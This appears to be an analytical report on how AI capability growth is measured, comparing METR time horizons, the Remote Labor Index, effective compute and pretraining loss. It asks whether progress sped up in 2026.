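METR published its first estimate in March 2025 and revised it in January 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. Between those dates, ryan_greenblatt calculated separate rates for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The latest figure is from METR's November 2026 update, as reported in Faisal's news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

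| Estimate | Models it covers | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, March 2025 | six recent models | 3 to 5 months | 5 to 16 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | about 185 days | 4 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | about 4 months | 8 times |
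| METR, January 2026 | 2025 only | about 3 months | 16 times |
| METR, November 2026 | recent frontier models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

All the estimates of the doubling time for recent models are shorter than the original seven months, but by different amounts. Each estimate covers a short period and few models. METR's public data up to May 2026 include 26 models, and not all set records.

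A doubling time is still more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, and they rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation accounted for failed human attempts. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how quickly they double.

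An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those people would finish sooner and the tasks would look shorter than they are. Recent models' horizons would then be too low compared with older models', and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

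### How large was the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. METR's results for the two models support very different conclusions about progress over that period.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 293 minutes | 719 minutes | 2.5 times as long | about 8 weeks |
| 80% horizon | about 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 1.4 times as long | about 5 months |

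Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes to the 50% time horizon, more than the 293 minutes added by everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The step was much less dramatic in raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of raw score, so this step added about eight points.

The 50% and 80% horizons grew by different factors because METR fits a separate slope for each model, and the slope for Opus 4.6 is shallower. Nguyen and Fithian report that using one slope for all models predicts unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. The difference in slopes may therefore be partly noise, and part of the jump in the 50% horizon may be luck.

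The slope can also produce strange results. If we change the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter. The extra successes raise the left end of the curve and make the whole curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, also made Opus 4.6's advance on the record smaller. Opus 4.6 improved on Anthropic's previous model by a factor of 2.5 but extended the record by a factor of 1.8.

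### Reaching the ceiling

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation and lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14 hours 30 minutes to 12 hours. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 3.6 doublings above the lower end, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

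Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test was nearly saturated. To find the task length at which a model starts to fail half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. But it had few very long tasks, the longest of which would take a person about 30 hours, and most of their lengths were guesses rather than measurements.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours). It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. From then on, the old test could show that a new model was very capable, but not how much it improved on the previous best.

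METR presented a new set of evaluations on November 20, 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

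If a working week is 40 hours, that is 1.7 doublings above Opus 4.6 in about seven months, or one every four months. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and METR estimated how long many of the longest tasks take. An error in those estimates could raise or lower the newest horizons but not the older ones, which would change the doubling time.

METR also tested work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved somewhat on test design, where they are graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these grades rank designs without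 measuring how far apart they are, so they can't show whether judgement improved as fast as programming. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Does the exponential come from human task times?

Sceptics point out that a graph of METR's raw scores looks almost the same as a graph of the logarithm of the time horizon. If each six-point gain in score doubles the horizon, a model that gains 18 points has a horizon eight times as long. They argue that the exponential curve therefore reflects how long tasks take people more than how fast AI improves.

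The choice of tasks can't be the cause, which rules out the simplest version of this argument. Suppose one test has ten tasks lasting 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, and another has ten tasks lasting 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 hours. A model that solves every task of up to four hours scores 80% on the first test and 40% on the second, but its horizon is about four hours on both. The spacing of the tasks affects how a score converts into a horizon and how precisely the horizon can be measured, but not the horizon itself.

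The stronger version concerns difficulty. A programmer might fix a typing error in a minute and redesign a large system in a month of work. The second job takes about ten thousand times as long, but few people would call it ten thousand times as hard. Suppose that each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time a person needs:

human time = 2^difficulty

If a task gets one unit harder each time its length doubles, models that can handle one more unit of difficulty every four months will double their time horizon every four months. Their time horizon grows exponentially even though their skill grows linearly.

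The evidence mostly supports this. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks is for AI models, based on which models solved it. Over most of the range, difficulty rises by about the same amount with each doubling of the time humans take, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

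That flat stretch affects the horizons of models from around the time of GPT-4, but it has little effect on METR's overall trend. METR's formula assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time, so it smooths over the flat part. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, and their rescaled estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore shows ability at these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

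An exponential time horizon alone is therefore not evidence of acceleration, since steady growth in ability would produce one. A shorter doubling time is evidence of acceleration. Models gain about ten points of raw score a year when the time horizon doubles every seven months, and about 18 when it doubles every four. Growth is faster on both scales, so the relationship between difficulty and human time doesn't explain the speed-up.

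Sceptics offer another explanation for the speed-up, based on the mix of tasks in METR's test. About a quarter of the tasks are very short, and most of the rest come from a collection called HCAST. By 2024, when the line on the graph became steeper, models could do most of the short tasks, so further gains came mainly from HCAST. If success on HCAST tasks is more sensitive to small gains in ability, the same improvement would raise scores more there. Some evidence supports this. The fitted curve predicts more successes on short tasks than models achieve, and METR's original trend was steeper when it used only HCAST.

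This could explain a single bend in 2024, around the time the ECI also bends. It explains less well why ryan_greenblatt's doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, when the best models had already passed the short tasks. That difference is based on few models, though. Fitting the trend to long tasks alone would be a better test, but older models fail nearly all of them.

### Counting the hours saved

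An employer pays about twice as much for a twelve-hour task as for a six-hour one, even if it isn't twice as hard. People who use time horizons can therefore reply to the sceptics that users care about time saved, and that the growth is exponential when measured in time.

Suppose that a model attempts a task that would take a person *T* hours and succeeds with probability *p*. Someone spends *c* hours checking the result and does the whole task by hand if the model failed. Then:

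average time saved = p × T − c

If checking takes one hour, a model with Opus 4.5's horizon saves 1.4 hours on a task at its 50% horizon, and a model with Opus 4.6's horizon saves 5 hours. The saving per task more than triples, although the raw score rises by only about eight points. This supports measuring progress in hours, but only if checking stays quick. If checking took half as long as the task itself, the saving at the 50% horizon would be zero for both models.

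An hour of work on METR's tasks also differs from a typical hour on the job. METR explains that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found that using AI made them anywhere from about 20% slower to about 20% faster.

Data from AI companies show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

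A constant gap between the test and real work would not affect the growth rate. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 means that real work lags the test by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. This evidence covers only four months, and it relies on predicted horizons for the newest models, which could have risen too fast. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), however, shows rapid improvement on tasks of a fixed length. The company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

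### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test was launched. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

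This test avoids some of METR's problems because it uses work that someone paid for and has people judge the results. But it grades each project as a pass or a failure. An agent that does nine-tenths of a project well and spoils the rest gets no credit, so scores can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds on each step 90% of the time has a 35% chance of finishing (0.9¹⁰). Raising the success rate per step by five points, to 95%, raises the chance of finishing by 25 points, to 60% (0.95¹⁰).

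| Success per step | Success on a ten-step task | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 97.5% | 78% | 27 |

The last column also suggests why time horizons might grow exponentially. Each time the failure rate per step halves, the model can handle a task about twice as long. If developers halved that rate every four months, the horizon would double every four months.

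We can apply the same calculation to the Remote Labor Index by treating every project as ten equally hard steps:

| | Projects passed | Implied success per step | Implied failure per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 69% | 31% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | 86% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 92% | 8% |

The pass rate rose more than sixteenfold, but success per step rose by only about a third. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the pass rate rose by about 20 points, slightly more than in the whole previous year. Success per step rose by only 6 points, compared with 16 in that previous year. A jump in the pass rate is therefore weak evidence that skill grew faster than before.

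These figures illustrate how a pass rate can jump, but they don't measure real steps. Agents can notice and repair mistakes, and some projects contain an obstacle that a particular model can never get past. METR's data don't fit the simple calculation well. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of failure, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would then be almost four hours, but METR measured 70 minutes. The model fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than the calculation predicts.

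Pass rates can also hide progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Models could still be improving rapidly below that standard. If a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step task rose from 50% to 70%, its pass rate would rise only from about 0.1% to 3%.

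## Can progress be measured by effective compute or pretraining loss?

Benchmarks, votes and work tests score finished models, while effective compute and pretraining loss apply earlier in development. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. It gives the most dramatic sign of a recent speed-up, having fallen about seven times as fast at OpenAI since February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. But the ECI shows no matching change, and loss hardly changed when reasoning models made their largest gains.

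### Computing power multiplied by efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer method needs than an older one to reach the same result. Multiplying them gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a laboratory uses four times as much compute as in some reference year, and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute is 12 times as large. The reference year's methods would have needed 12 times the original compute to produce an equally good model. Releasing the model in several versions doesn't change this figure.

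A company can count the operations used in training, but it has to estimate efficiency by comparing models of different ages. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition models and found that newer methods could match AlexNet, an influential model from 2012, with 1/44 of the compute.

### Estimating efficiency from scaling laws

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the same thing for language models. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, known amounts of training text and published losses on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data:

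loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

*N* is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

Between 2012 and 2023, methods improved, so newer models had lower loss than older ones with the same number of parameters (*N*) and amount of training data (*D*). The researchers treated each year of research as if it had enlarged *N* and *D*. Suppose a year of better methods makes a model perform as if it had 1.5 times the parameters and twice the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so efficiency has tripled, as in the example above.

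"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times, with more of the growth coming from physical compute than from algorithms.

Ho and colleagues warn against taking the figure of 22,000 literally, because their data doesn't show a saving that large. The benefit of a new method often depends on the size of the training run, so a method that triples efficiency for a large model may not help a small one. The transformer, the design behind current language models, can be less efficient in small runs than an older design called the LSTM.

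The approach is also poorly suited to detecting acceleration, because it assumes that efficiency improves by the same percentage every year. The researchers did test for a single change in that rate, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Only the 2017 cutoff showed a pronounced difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they could have missed a smaller one with the data they had.

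### Why later estimates are higher

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method behind the ECI, estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. The table converts the estimates into the same units.

| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, main result | about 8 months | 2.8 times |
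| The same paper, 90% interval | 2 to 22 months | 1.5 to 64 times |
| The same paper, preferred version of the equation | 6.1 months | 3.9 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 months | 6 times |

If methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, they will be 23 times as efficient after three years. At 6 times a year, they will be 216 times as efficient. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would then be equivalent to about 10²⁷ operations with 2023 methods at the lower rate, or about 10²⁸ at the higher rate.

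The higher estimate lies well inside the 2024 study's interval, so it is not evidence that algorithms started to improve faster. The two papers also measured different things. The 2024 study used loss and deliberately excluded improvements made after pretraining. Benchmark scores come from finished models, so an estimate based on them also includes gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

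Another problem with estimates for recent models is that the leading American companies don't publish their training compute. Outsiders have to guess it, and a guess that is too high makes the methods look less efficient than they are. For example, if effective compute rose 12-fold and physical compute doubled, efficiency rose sixfold, but outsiders who believe physical compute rose fourfold will conclude that efficiency only tripled.

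Public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for training, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's figures. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model either and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

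Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. The 2024 study found that compute contributed more than algorithms from 2014 to 2023, and that the contribution of algorithms declined over time. The two findings are compatible because Kaplan describes a later period and includes progress after pretraining. Compute also contributes to better algorithms. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since laboratories need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Counting the operations in one training run leaves out most of that work.

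Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Training compute alone would then show no progress, however quickly the models improved.

### How pretraining loss works

To measure loss, researchers give a model a text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

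loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.15. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

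Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, because a program can store a text in less space if it can predict most of what comes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a huge amount of data. On this view, tracking how well models compress text is the key to understanding progress.

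Pretraining loss doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also show a general improvement before anyone has written a test for the resulting abilities.

Measuring loss on private text also avoids a common problem with public benchmarks, whose questions often end up in training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 partly by its loss on the company's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of training.

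### From loss back to effective compute

The scaling law connects the two measures. If a laboratory always splits extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, the law simplifies to roughly this:

loss = E + K ÷ (effective compute)^γ

With invented values of 0.5 for *E*, 0.1 for γ and 0.90 for the starting loss, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about a fifth of the loss above 0.5. Loss falls to 0.82 after one tenfold increase, 0.75 after two and 0.70 after three. Each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady exponential growth in effective compute should produce a loss curve that flattens over time. If the curve gets steeper instead, either effective compute is growing faster or something else has changed.

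It is much harder to calculate how much faster, because nobody outside the companies knows *E*. OpenAI's loss on its own code was 0.902 for o3, from April 2025, and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026. With γ at 0.1, that fall implies that effective compute grew about fivefold if *E* is zero but about 75-fold if *E* is 0.5. Ho and colleagues mostly left *E* out of their equation because their data couldn't determine it. That had little effect on their halving times, but the estimate here depends heavily on *E*.

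The published losses also don't show how much of the extra effective compute came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two.

### OpenAI's curve since GPT-3.5

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, and one unreleased model, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. The first two figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the others from 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token (a geometric mean, e^−loss).

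| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for METR by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

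The exact multiple is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The later trend line also covers only nine months.

The earlier rate averages two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.008 in the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had a lower loss, but OpenAI's later models didn't keep that improvement at first. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 on this measure almost three years later, and that GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5. The new decline in loss began with GPT-5.3.

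### Catching up or speeding up?

A long plateau followed by a steep fall could mean that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that this should be the default explanation. According to this argument, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, combined two years of research. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply those two years of improvements and use the extra chips it had acquired in the meantime. Spud and GPT-6.2 seem to be five or six months apart, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for another large run.

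The endpoints fit this account. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year. If OpenAI had made and released that progress evenly, the chart would show a straight line, with no acceleration. But under a scaling law with a fixed exponent, loss falls more slowly over time when effective compute grows at a constant rate. Even a straight line over four years would therefore require that growth rate to rise.

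Anthropic's pretraining losses offer a partial check, because Anthropic did not have such a long plateau. Kaplan published them on December 4 in reply to Pachocki. Anthropic uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The yearly rates below come from the losses listed in 机器之心's article. The article gives September as the release date of Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's announcement is dated November 9, so the table uses November.

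| Period | From | To | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | Claude 1 (0.313) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.279) | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| June 2024 to April 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.279) | Claude Mythos Preview (0.250) | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| April to November 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (0.250) | Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| April to November 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (0.250) | Newest internal model (0.225) | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

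Among released models, loss fell somewhat faster in 2026 than in the two years before, but no faster than in 2023 and early 2024. The speed-up is clear only if we include the newest internal model. Including it probably exaggerates the speed-up, because Mythos Preview is dated from when outsiders first used it, while the internal model's date includes no release delay. An internal model from August reached a loss of 0.238 about three months before Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, the first released Claude model to match it.

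METR likewise concludes that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of this difference to OpenAI's flat period. Much of the sevenfold change therefore seems specific to OpenAI, and the evidence that pretraining has accelerated across the industry is weaker.

If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when its unreleased model's loss was 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. Pachocki thinks a similar rapid series of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or almost a year and a half at the earlier rate.

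However, probably no one can say what a model will be able to do at a loss of 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but that link became known only afterward.

### Could the bend be a measurement artefact?

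Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and existential risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. One of his criticisms is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers now train their models on more code than they used to. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it has improved less at everything else.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against a pure code effect. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, using only texts newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text rose and fell together, and the choice between them hardly affected the results. But these were not OpenAI's models, and a company that shifted its training towards code more sharply than the open-weight developers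 did could still see an unusually large fall in loss.

Loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. In the four-token example above, the negative logarithms add up to 4.6. If a new tokenizer joined the first two tokens into one, the total could stay the same, but it would be divided by three instead of four. The loss would then rise from 1.15 to 1.53, even though the model predicted the text equally well.

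If OpenAI didn't correct for the change in tokenizer, and the new tokens were longer on average, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart shows. The flat period would then be partly an artifact of the new tokenizer, and the later acceleration would be smaller than sevenfold. But the 2024 change can't explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, though a second tokenizer change might.

Ordinary training decisions can also change the measured loss. Kaplan's examples include how quickly developers lower the learning rate near the end of training, whether they add other training objectives, and whether the test text has the same format as the training text. Each can make the loss look worse without making the finished model less capable. A company that changed these decisions between generations could therefore produce a bend in the loss trend with no matching change in ability.

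OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz still doubts that the bend is an artefact, and the size of the fall in loss supports his view. Loss fell by 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly twice as much as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These problems could change the size of the acceleration considerably, but only a large error would remove it.

### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss, even if measured perfectly, covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and found large gains in capability at almost constant loss.

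| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 (OpenAI's scale) | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 (OpenAI's scale) | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 (OpenAI's scale) | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 (OpenAI's scale) | 137 |

The three Claude models came out within eight months of each other. The second and third releases showed no improvement in loss, but together they raised the score by 10.5 points. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning.

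GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. Even the lower bound isn't strict. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable despite having infinite loss on any text that contains one.

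Loss is more informative when models have had similar post-training. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o were both non-reasoning models, and the one whose loss was 0.028 lower scored ten points higher. At that ratio, the 0.141 fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points, even without any improvement in post-training. The actual gain was 27 points. One pair of models is a weak basis for a ratio, but the result shows why a sevenfold change in the slope of loss doesn't imply a sevenfold change in the growth of capability.

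Ivanov's 19 models give a better estimate of how much progress bypasses loss. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI from two things, the loss of its base model (adjusted for differences between tokenizers) and its release date:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of *c* is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so a model released a year after another with an equally good base would score about seven points higher. The open-weight frontier rose 13.3 points a year over the same period. About half of that rise (52%, interval 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss, such as better reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the share is similar for the leading closed models.

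In a METR research note of December 5, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest why OpenAI's loss bends in 2026 while the ECI and METR's own capability index do not. They propose that models also differ in how well they use additional output, the text they write while working through a problem. Both indices let models write at length, so a model that makes better use of long reasoning can score higher even if its base model has hardly improved. OpenAI says that reasoning at length does not lower a model's loss.

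The balance between reasoning and pretraining as sources of progress may have shifted. Suppose better reasoning adds 12 points to an index in one year and pretraining adds two, and the next year reasoning adds five and pretraining nine. The index rises 14 points in both years, even though pretraining's contribution more than quadruples. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a kind of note that receives less review than its full reports. But the hypothesis fits OpenAI's history, in which loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3 while scores rose quickly.

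### Which gains each measure captures

The table compares the measures by source of improvement. "Effective compute" here means the version that researchers estimate from loss.

| Source of improvement | Training compute | Effective compute | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger pretraining run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More efficient pretraining | No | Yes | Yes |
| More training on the kind of text used for the test | No | Yes, but may overstate the general gain | Yes, but may overstate the general gain |
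| Reinforcement learning | Only the operations it uses | No | Almost none |
| Longer reasoning on each question | No | No | No |

Researchers could include the last two rows by estimating effective compute from benchmark scores, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did. But the estimate would then have the same problems as the benchmarks, and it would no longer be an independent check on a combined index. Pretraining loss is an independent check, but only on the base model. Companies often build several models on one base. If each is better than the last, a capability index will rise with each release, while loss will improve only when the company releases a model with a new base.

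## Did capability growth speed up in 2026?

On tasks with clear right answers, Anthropic's models have probably improved 1.3 to 2 times as fast since late 2025 as they did before. The public frontier across all companies showed no clear change of pace up to mid-2026, although its latest scores may be an early sign of one. These findings are compatible because they cover different models and compare them with different earlier periods.

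### One jump, two growth rates

The argument about 2026 began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7 and offered only to partners. Anthropic scored it on the AECI, which uses the ECI's method but adds internal benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the AECI contains more programming and more long tasks that a model carries out alone, while mathematics matters more at the top of the public ECI.

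Mythos Preview scored about 161, about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 61 days earlier. At Anthropic's earlier rate, eight points would have taken about six months. Anthropic then compared growth before and after a breakpoint it chose. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

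Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and the newer model fit the earlier trend. In the Opus 4.7 system card (the document that describes the model's tests), Anthropic fitted a line to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the usual error.

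These numbers show how the choice of breakpoint produces the speed-up. Suppose that every model up to the breakpoint lies on the old line and the newest model lies above it. Then:

apparent speed-up = 1 + jump ÷ (old rate × time since the breakpoint)

| Breakpoint | Time to Mythos Preview | Speed-up from the formula | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 3.6 times | 4.28 times |
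| Opus 4.5 | 4.4 months | 2.2 times | 1.86 times |
| One year earlier | 12 months | 1.4 times | – |
| Two years earlier | 24 months | 1.2 times | – |

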